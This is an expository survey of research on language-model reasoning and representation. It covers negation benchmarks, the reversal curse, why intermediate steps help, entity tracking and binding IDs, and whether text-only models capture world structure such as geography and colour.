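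A good test of negation changes the negation and leaves most of the passage unchanged. CondaQA, a 2022 benchmark that *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) still uses, pairs one question with four versions of a passage: the original, which contains a negation, a paraphrase of it, a version in which the negation applies to something else, and a version without the negation. A model that ignores "not" will give the same answer each time.

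Negation still causes errors in some recent tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2026 study by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. The models were making ethical decisions, so the results may also reflect how they handle ethical questions. The results don't measure how well the strongest 2026 models reason, let alone how well those models would have reasoned before training that rewarded correct conclusions.

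### The reversal curse

The failure is starker when the model learned the facts in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B.

The loss formula shows how this can happen. When a model trains on *Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer*, the penalty at the last name is

$$-\log q(\text{Mary Lee Pfeiffer}\mid \text{Tom Cruise's mother is})$$

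Training on a sentence that names Tom Cruise before his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, makes her name more probable after his. The sentence also trains the model to predict "Tom Cruise", but only from the text before it, and there is none if the name starts the document. The loss on this sentence doesn't depend on the probability of "Tom Cruise" after *Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is*, so training can reduce the loss to almost nothing without changing that probability.

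A perfect predictor of human text would learn such a fact in both directions, because people who know it sometimes state it the other way round. Berglund and colleagues therefore call the reversal curse a failure of meta-learning. The training text contains many facts stated in both orders, but the models don't apply this pattern to a new fact.

To test this, they invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on facts about them. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of texts, in this case still by next-token prediction. For 30 facts, the name always came before the description, as in *Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"*. For another 30, the description came first. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders to help the models learn that facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order.

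After learning facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) gave the right name for 96.7% of test prompts in the same order and 0.1% of prompts in the reverse order. For facts it had learned with the name first, the figures were 50.0% and 0.0%. In 12 training runs across four model sizes, the probabilities of the correct name and a random name never differed by a statistically significant amount. Changing the training settings, using a Llama model and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents didn't help.

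Tests on real celebrities gave a similar but less clear result. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child in 33% of those pairs. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 got right in the first. Also, nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training text. Base Llama models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

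Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect this extreme, though people do find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards. Models can infer "B is A" without this difficulty when "A is B" is in the prompt. Fine-tuning isn't the only cause of the failure, since Allen-Zhu and Li found the same complete failure in models they trained from scratch.

Berglund and colleagues' tentative explanation is that each update is "myopic". Training on "A is B" may add information about B to the network's representation of A, because that helps with the current prediction. The update doesn't take into account that adding information about A to the representation of B would help with later predictions.

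### Remedies for the reversal curse

Changing the training task helps models recall reversed facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on such facts for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. This result is more convincing than the comparison with GLM because the two models differ in other ways too.

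Changing the text also helps, even with ordinary next-token prediction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order when they reversed the text. These models did far better on reversed facts than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues think a larger corpus wouldn't be enough, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law. A few things come up constantly and a huge number hardly ever do, so many rare facts will appear in only one order, however much text developers collect.

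In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. When the facts about invented celebrities were in the prompt, the model reversed them almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero on a four-option test where random guessing would score 25%, because it always chose names that had followed descriptions during training. The low score therefore partly reflects this learned bias, and the comparison of name probabilities in GPT-3 is better evidence that the reverse link is missing.

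The experiments also included syllogisms with made-up words, such as *All glon are yomp. All troff are glon.* The correct conclusion is *All troff are yomp*. Fine-tuned models did better than chance, possibly because simple word association gives the right answer for some forms, but models did much better with the premises in the prompt.

The reversal curse was weaker when facts supported one another. The experimenters built 110 categories based on real ones, replaced the words with nonsense, and described the categories in 2,200 short documents. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals with these documents. A model that has read that birds include eagles may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds.

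To remedy this, they had a language model read the training documents and write out what followed from them, including reversals, then added this text to the fine-tuning data. On many of the tests, the fine-tuned model then did better than a model with the original documents in its prompt. The added text was supposed to contain no new facts, only conclusions from the originals that the model hadn't drawn during training. These experiments used a single model family, and the prompted version was instruction-tuned, so they don't isolate the effect of prediction as well as the GPT-3 experiment does.

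### Hidden facts that models do infer

Models can combine evidence from thousands of documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. When asked which city the label stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also pick out a typical local food from a list that included food from neighbouring countries.

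In another test, the models learned 19 simple functions, such as adding 14, from inputs and outputs alone. They could often write the function as a line of code, and could work back from an output to its input. This second ability looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could already invert simple functions, whereas no earlier training could have taught a model which invented director made an invented film.

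Fine-tuning did better here than putting examples in the prompt, the opposite of what happened with the reversals and syllogisms. The prompts held at most 200 examples, and the model couldn't write out its reasoning. But the tasks also differ in what lowers the training loss. Thousands of training documents include a distance from City 50337, and a network can lower its loss on all of them by representing where the city is. Storing a reversed fact doesn't lower the loss on any document that states the fact in only one order.

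Results were less reliable with more complex hidden facts. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly. Most of the models were chat models, so the experiments show what next-token training can add to a model that already knows a lot, but they don't separate the earlier contributions of pretraining and post-training.

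### Why intermediate steps help

A model may have read in one encyclopedia article that Paris is the capital of France and in another what the climate of Paris is like, but never have read about the climate of "France's capital". If it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, it can then use the word "Paris", which often appears near descriptions of the city's climate, to continue. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that intermediate steps help because text mostly discusses closely related things together.

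If A affects C only through B, the missing probability is

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

where the sum covers all possible values of B. As an example, if A is true, B is 90% likely. C is 90% likely when B is true and 10% likely when it is false. The true probability of C given A is then $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$.

Their theorem covers chains of variables where training shows only neighbouring pairs. It assumes the usual loss plus a term that pulls every prediction towards an even guess. A and C never appear together, so only this extra term affects the direct estimate, which ends up at 0.5. The model learns the links between neighbours, but in weakened form. If 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.1 becomes 0.2, going through B gives $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, which is much closer to the true value than 0.5 is.

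They then trained small transformers from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. Each document gave the values of a few variables from one neighbourhood, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. Estimates for those pairs were much more accurate when the model first generated values for other variables that it selected.

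The benefit largely disappeared when the documents covered almost all the variables at once. It also depended on real neighbourhoods. When documents grouped variables according to the structure of a different world, the models didn't learn links they could chain together. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help either, so the extra computation that comes with more tokens can't explain the improvement. By contrast, padding with blank spaces accounted for much of the gain in the entailment scores.

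This is evidence about prediction alone, because nobody rewarded the models for reasoning. They wrote intermediate values because their training documents were lists of variables and values. Real writers often skip steps, so a base model may too. Writing out steps also helps only if the model can recall each link in the direction required. For example, a model that can recall the mother from the son but not the son from the mother may still fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, unless it happens to generate Tom Cruise's name and check it.

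### Objective, data and architecture

The reliance on remembered conclusions follows fairly directly from the objective. Writers are more likely to affirm a well-known statement, so a better predictor of ordinary text should keep using that information unless the context makes clear that only the premise counts. Base models can sometimes respond to such a context. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues report that a few worked examples took Chinchilla from strong content bias to near-perfect accuracy on comparisons like the one about puddles and seas. In harder arguments, examples improved accuracy only a little and didn't remove the bias.

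The reversal curse comes from combining left-to-right prediction with text that states a fact in only one order. Changing either one greatly reduces the problem, so it isn't an inherent limit of next-token prediction. It is still a serious weakness when models train on ordinary text, particularly for rare facts.

There is less reason to blame the architecture. Transformers easily reverse facts given in the prompt, and they learn reversed facts when the training text includes them. Berglund and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers store facts as one-way associations, but that may result from how developers train them. None of these experiments compared transformers with a different kind of network. The architecture may still affect what a model does in cases the loss doesn't constrain. For pairs that never appeared together in training, Prystawski and colleagues' transformers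 tended to rely on how common each value was overall, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

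## Tracking people and things within a text

Some of what people call reference is a relation between expressions. In *Arthur owns a dog and it follows him everywhere*, a reader can tell that "it" means the dog without knowing which dog the writer had in mind. "A dog" introduces a discourse entity, a person or thing that later expressions can refer to. "It" refers to the same entity, so the two expressions corefer. Later sentences can change what is true of the entity, for instance if Arthur sells the dog.

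Good prediction sometimes requires all of this. Consider a short story:

*Mia put a letter in the drawer. Then she moved it to the basket and put a coin in the drawer. Later she took the letter out of the*

The next word should be "basket", although "drawer" is more frequent, more recent and the only container mentioned in the same sentence as the word "letter". To predict "basket", a model has to connect "it" with the letter and let the second sentence override the first. As with subject-verb agreement, such cases are too rare to affect the average loss much, so researchers have to test tracking directly.

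The best-known tests of pronouns are Winograd schemas. In *The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big*, "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The original published set is small, and people have discussed it widely online. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, it found some of the schemas in the training text, though it estimated that this had little effect on the score. The schemas also test knowledge of the world, such as what fits into what, so newly written tests are better evidence of tracking.

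### Phrases that introduce nothing

*Arthur doesn't own a dog* also contains "a dog", but it doesn't introduce a dog that later sentences can refer to, so *It follows him everywhere* would be an odd continuation. (An exception is *Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote*, which makes sense if the writer means a specific mistake.) In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 base models distinguish sentences that introduce an entity from those that don't.

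Their first experiment compared pairs like *Michael baked a cake* and *Michael didn't bake a cake*. For each context $C$, they took a continuation $R$ that refers to the cake (*and it was the best thing at the picnic*) and a neutral one, $N$ (*and it's not a big deal*), and computed

$$\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid C)+P(N\mid C)}$$

This should be higher when there is a cake. It was higher for nearly all items with negation, "wants to" and "failed to". With "I doubt that", the models performed at about chance, but people's answers were mixed too. A model could also pass without tracking anything if it has learned that an "it" after a negated sentence often refers to nothing in particular.

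The second experiment made that shortcut useless by putting both kinds of phrase in one context, such as *Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat*. After this, *The shirt is blue* should be more probable than *The hat is blue*. People got almost all of these right. Most of the models did better than chance on most constructions, but not reliably. When Schuster and Linzen swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four versions 52.3% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3.

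GPT-3 also made such mistakes in its own writing. After *Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag*, it continued with *The bag is not stuffed*. Schuster and Linzen doubted that more data alone would lead to humanlike tracking. However, larger models were clearly more systematic, and GPT-3 is old by 2026 standards.

### Boxes and computer code

Early evidence that models track changes in entities' states came from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), who reported that a probe could recover the states of about 75% of entities from two networks given texts about things like beakers of coloured liquid. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the beaker results. In 87.6% of cases, the beaker either hadn't changed or was empty at the end, often because of an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker", which gives the answer by itself. On the remaining cases,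 the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

Kim and Schuster designed a harder task. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, then up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. The model has to list everything in a given box. If no operation has affected that box, the model can just copy the original description, so they reported results by how many operations had affected the box.

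When Kim and Schuster tested whether models could track the changing contents of boxes, GPT-3 mostly repeated the original contents. One GPT-3.5 model, trained on code and with human feedback, was still completely right in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to a box. Another GPT-3.5 model, trained on code but without human feedback, also beat the GPT-3 models. Versions of GPT-3 tuned on human demonstrations did not show this ability. So human feedback wasn't necessary, and code training seemed to matter.

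OpenAI had disclosed little about how these models differed, so the comparison was uncertain. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open base models with versions trained further on code. The code versions were clearly better at tracking entities for Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek, but only slightly better for Llama 2 7B and Gemma. Extra maths training had no consistent benefit.

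Code is also text, so this result is more about which text a model learns to predict than about the limits of prediction. Programs constantly change the values of variables, and later lines depend on those values, so code may contain more places where tracking helps predict the next token. The code versions had also trained on at least hundreds of billions of extra tokens, and the comparison didn't include models trained on the same amount of extra prose.

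### Tracking in ordinary stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the box task is too much like executing a program. They wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room, with one to four objects. They compared the probabilities that base models assigned to two continuations, such as *Later, Dora picked up the watch from the basket* and the same sentence with "bag" instead of "basket". They also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

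People chose the right continuation 79.3% of the time. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and it reached the human level at 410 million. Instruction tuning made OLMo 2 much better at answering direct questions about where things were, by up to 52 points, but didn't make it better at choosing between continuations. At 1 billion parameters, its accuracy at choosing fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base model could therefore already track where things were, and tuning mostly helped it express this in its answers.

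These stories are much easier than the box task in one respect. In all the published examples, the sentence describing an object's last move names the container it ends up in, so a model can find that sentence and copy the container. Listing the contents of a box requires combining several operations. The study also can't establish whether training on code is necessary, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 include code.

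### How a model binds an attribute to an entity

To answer questions about a passage, a model has to track which attribute belongs to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this in short passages, such as one where Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. A model can learn from training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only this passage links Bob to Thailand, so that link has to be somewhere in the activations.

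They found that the model attaches matching markers, called binding IDs, to the two members of a pair. "Alice" and "France" get the markers for the first pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get those for the second. The activation at a country $a$ in pair $k$ is roughly a sum,

$$\Gamma(a,k)=f(a)+b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ is the marker. Names work the same way, with their own markers. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose marker matches his.

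Swapping activations confirmed this in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. When the experimenters replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another passage, such as Italy, the model answered as if Alice lived in Rome, but its answer about Bob stayed the same.

They also swapped only the markers, by estimating the average difference between the second marker and the first, then adding it at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand". The model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, so its accuracy on the original passage fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the markers on the names as well restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

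Binding IDs don't depend on which people or things are paired. IDs taken from passages about coloured shapes even worked in passages about capitals, giving 71% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, though they found a different mechanism for one question format.

### What fine-tuning adds

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model looks up a box. Their prompts list seven boxes and then ask about one, as in *The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the*. Four groups of attention heads do most of the work:

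1. At the first "F", heads gather information about the phrase it belongs to.
2. At the second "F", heads look back to the first one and pick up where its object is in the list.
3. At the final "the", heads collect that position from the second "F".
4. Other heads at "the" go to that position and fetch "apple".

The model mainly passes along a position in the list and looks up the object only at the end. This is consistent with binding IDs if they work like ordinal numbers, marking the first pair, the second pair and so on. The circuit has only 72 attention heads, but by itself it answered 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the whole model. Guessing randomly among the seven objects would be correct 14% of the time.

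Fine-tuning on conversations barely changed the score. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised it to 82% by strengthening a mechanism that pretraining had already built. The original 72 heads still accounted for nearly nine tenths of that score, and the arithmetic models had added more heads that performed the same functions. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from these models into the base model, the base model did as well as the arithmetic models.

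Nothing moves in these prompts, however. On the full box task, Kim and colleagues found that one of the same arithmetic models got 5.9% of the changed boxes right, compared with 4.3% for its base model. Neither did better than a random baseline, so being better at looking up what a box contains evidently isn't enough to keep track of changes to its contents.

### Updating without a running record

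In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found evidence that their main model, the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, does the box task by gathering the relevant operations all at once, after the prompt specifies which box it is asking about. They found no sign, in the models they examined, of the mental list of contents that a person might keep and revise after each operation. At the last token of the prompt, probes of Code Llama for whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90% accurate, where chance was about 50%. Probes for where each mentioned object was, whichever box the prompt asked about, stayed below 30%.

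This is a reasonable strategy for a transformer, which can look back at the whole text. But it led to a flawed way of handling removal. *Remove the jar from Box 2* makes the model tag the jar as removed, without tying the tag to Box 2. This usually works in the original task because no object is ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations, and the table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out in each.

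| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first case is a little unfair, since a reader might take "Box 0" for a slip, but the second doesn't have this problem. Erasing the tag in Code Llama brought the missing object back in 66% of the failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. It helped in only 24% of the failures in the third, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

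*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a similar result for passages in which two things swap places. The model changes the link it needs for the answer rather than rebuilding the whole scene.

Long lists also make tracking harder. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, found that looking things up by position works well near the beginning and end of a context but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models rely more on other cues. In Code Llama, information about which box an operation affected also weakened as the number of operations grew.

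Newer models can do better, particularly if they write out intermediate steps. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track states in its three tasks, while the previous generation often started well but failed after a certain number of steps. But a model that succeeds on short passages may not be able to follow a novel. Drożdż and Heilbron point to a 2025 study in which models much larger than Pythia still did worse than people at finding plot holes.

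### Following a pothlard

Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects in their stories with made-up words, so that someone might put a "pothlard" in a drawer and later move it to a basket. These stories were at least $10^{17}$ times less probable under the models than the ordinary ones, but the models' accuracy at locating the object stayed within three percentage points.

Coreference therefore doesn't require a word to refer to anything in the world. Binding IDs suggest how this is possible, since the marker for the first pair is the same whatever that pair contains. People can follow a story about a pothlard too, so a model's ability to do this doesn't show that its ordinary words refer to nothing. But success at tracking can't settle whether "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris. That depends on other things, such as whether the model's internal states match real places or whether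 the model inherits the name's reference from the people who wrote its training text.

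## World structure in models trained only on text

The best-known argument that text can't connect words to things is a thought experiment about an octopus, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding patterns, but it starts with no English and has never seen anything on land. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to almost any message. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

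The octopus handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one, the octopus can reply that it's a cool idea without knowing what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

The octopus story contains two separate claims. One is that messages don't determine what words stand for, so the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The other is a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when someone needs help with something in the world. Bender and Koller, quoted in Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), say that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it can't connect its utterances to the world.

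The prediction looks weaker for language models than for the octopus. The octopus learned from only two people's messages, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks, and a 2026 chat model will give reasonable advice about both. Bender and Koller could choose a more unusual emergency, but how well a model performs would then depend on how far it can generalise from what people have written.

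A system's good advice doesn't settle what its words refer to. People can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, and a system could in principle give excellent advice while its words referred to nothing. The theorem about programs with a hidden constant doesn't settle the question either, because it is about the limits of what a learner can compute, and the octopus's trouble with coconuts doesn't come from a lack of computation.

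### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. They can also infer that a king of San Francisco would presumably live in the Presidio, although there is no such king.

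Words for ordinary objects can also be hard to define by what they refer to. A country could make postage stamps from clear glass, make them too small to see, or replace them with online codes. In each case, roughly, someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Piantadosi and Hill favour conceptual role theory, which holds that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in such relations to other concepts, like payment, letters and delivery. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, relevant to some words but not others.

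They think text can reveal these roles because people's concepts produced the text, much as measurements of the moon's movement can reveal gravity because gravity produced the movement. They also think that whether a given model has learned the roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick similarly argues that researchers should settle the question by studying the representations and not by thought experiment alone.

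The theory works best for logical words such as "and", which doesn't stand for any object. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) explains that many of the theory's supporters think the rules for making inferences with "and" determine what it means. The theory is harder to apply to "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the word's role, such as what a coconut looks like, so they disagree with Bender and Koller partly about how much of meaning that part accounts for.

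*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that conceptual role theories have traditionally required sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine, so similar vectors for similar words are not enough. A model that has learned who Tom Cruise's mother is but can't name her son has learned only part of the relevant conceptual role.

Piantadosi and Hill also make a stronger claim, that having the right relations between concepts lets you work out what those concepts refer to. If so, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could learn from text alone what "coconut" refers to. For this to work, models trained on text must mirror the structure of the world, and that structure must be enough to pick out particular things in it.

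### Colour words

Colour is a good test because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people, and a text-only model has never seen any. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people, and placed the samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look.

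For the 18 most common colour words, they then made two tables of similarities between every pair of words. One was based on the colours that people had called by each name, and the other on a model's vectors for the words. A rank correlation between the tables is 1 if all the pairs are in the same order in both and about 0 if the tables are unrelated. When the colour words appeared in a fixed set of simple sentences, the best layer of BERT reached 0.24 and the best layer of ELECTRA, another model from that period, reached 0.23. The correlations were no longer significant after they shuffled the colours.

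The match is real but weak, and simpler methods find it too. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector, also reached 0.23, and one table of which words occur near each other reached 0.17. None of the study's three main models predicts the next token. BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words, and ELECTRA detects replaced words. The study therefore shows that text contains some of the structure of colour, but it doesn't measure how much of that structure next-token prediction extracts.

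### Reading a map off a model

The evidence on places and dates comes from base models. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the Llama 2 base models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a property by adding up the activations with suitable weights:

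$$\text{latitude}\approx w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_da_d$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_d$ are the activations and $d$ is 8,192 for the largest model. A second set of weights gives the longitude. The experimenters fitted the weights on some of the names and tested them on others. They did the same for smaller regions and for dates. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

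| Names | What the probe predicts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Location | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Location | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Location | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

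A more flexible probe, a small neural network, did barely better, so a weighted sum captures most of the recoverable information. The low scores for New York are unsurprising because most of its schools and bridges are obscure.

With thousands of adjustable weights, however, a probe can learn things that the model hasn't. Testing on new names guards against simple memorisation. Another control is to shuffle the answers, because if a probe can fit shuffled answers about as well as real ones, its success is little evidence about the model. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from word vectors to colours, then fitted it again after randomly swapping the colours. The share of variation explained was up to 0.76 higher with the real colours for BERT, but it was also 0.70 to 0.72 higher for the simpler word-count methods.

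Shuffling doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe, rather than Llama, supplies the geography. If Llama represents only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where each country is and put every town at its country's centre. The result would still look like a map of the world.

To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 50%. For the largest model, the error was 7.1% when the fitting data included other places in the same country and 16.4% when it didn't. The probe put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction from the rest, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of the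 world, and that the probe learns to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result.

A model may not use a property to produce its answers even if a probe can read that property perfectly from its activations. For example, the spelling of a town's name often suggests a language, and the language suggests a region, so a probe might get the town's longitude from activations that the model uses only for spelling. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for dates, using a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model that tracked release dates. They gave the model prompts about a song, a film and a book that ended with *was written in 19*. Setting the neuron to different values changed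 the decade the model predicted.

As with colour, much of this geography can be recovered from simple patterns in text. Researchers had already recovered rough positions of well-known cities from how often text mentions them together. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, a fictional place, in the same way.

### Matching two models without a dictionary

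Two models usually represent the same sentence with different vectors. To translate between them, researchers normally start from sentences that both models have processed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between models' vectors without any such shared sentences.

They took a million passages embedded by one model and a million *different* passages embedded by another, and trained a translator between the two sets of vectors with three main requirements. A second network, trained to spot translated vectors, should be unable to tell them from the target model's own. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back should return the original. Translation should also preserve the relations between vectors, such as which are close together.

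They then translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the target model was the right one. When the two models were built on different underlying networks, the translator was right 82% to 100% of the time, while the unchanged vectors scored roughly zero.

This can work for the same reason that you can align two unlabelled maps of Norway. The coastline is so irregular that the maps match in only one position. The models' spaces must be irregular in much the same way, even though the models differ in design and training data.

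However, the experimenters trained the translators on questions and answers from Wikipedia, and on medical records the figure was only 1% to 60% for models with different underlying networks. The method also needed several random starts, and leaving out any one of its main parts reduced the score to zero.

The main limitation of this result for the octopus argument is that both models learned from text. They may agree because people write in consistent ways, whether or not the shared structure matches anything outside the text. Jha and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model trained partly on images, and got scores between 0% and 72% depending on the pair and direction, but the vectors in that test still represented text, not pictures. The main models were also designed to put similar texts close together, so their agreement isn't evidence about next-token prediction alone. Søgaard cites a more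 relevant 2023 study in which his group aligned language models with vision models using very few paired examples.

### Where the match breaks down

A person can understand "two" without seeing or touching anything in particular, but not "red". Chalmers argues that the evidence from psychology favours a weak form of concept empiricism, which holds that *some* human concepts partly consist of sensory experience or sensory representation. The strong form, which holds that all of them do, has much less support. He concludes that a being without senses could think, though with significant limits on what it could think about.

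If he's right, text-only models should resemble people most on the abstract aspects of words and least on those that involve the body. Qihui Xu and colleagues reported this pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, after comparing how language models and people rated several thousand words. The ratings agreed fairly well on features such as emotional tone, less well on sensory features, and worst on motor features, such as which part of the body you use to act on the thing a word names. Models also trained on images agreed with people more on visual features. The models were chatbots, so post-training may have affected their ratings, but missing sensory information is the most natural explanation.

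Models can also fail to learn structure that is fully present in their training data. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. The models also performed badly when forced to make detours.

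In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets. The predicted forces followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

The two results show that you can't infer a coherent map from good predictions, because a patchwork of local shortcuts, like the nearest-noun rule in grammar, may predict almost as well. They don't show that Llama's map of the world is equally bad. But a successful probe doesn't rule out a patchwork, because it shows only that some information about location is present, not that the model can plan a route with it.

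### Newman's objection

Even if a model mirrors the structure of the world well, that may not be enough to give words their reference. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell that any collection with enough members can be organized to have a given structure. Shared structure alone therefore may not determine which things the words refer to.

A model's vectors for Paris, Lyon and Nice are at certain distances from one another. We could name any three spoons after the cities and define the "spoon-distance" between two of them as the distance between the corresponding vectors. The spoons would then have exactly the same structure as the vectors. We could do this with any three objects, so having the same structure as France can't be what makes "Paris" refer to Paris.

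Søgaard replies that we aren't free to choose the relations, because similarity in a language model is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is fixed before anyone compares the model with the world. He also requires the relations in a model to be ones that people can recognise, such as distance in space or being a kind of something. This requirement excludes spoon-distance. He adds that the match is at best a simplified copy, so some of the standard objections to perfect copies don't apply to it.

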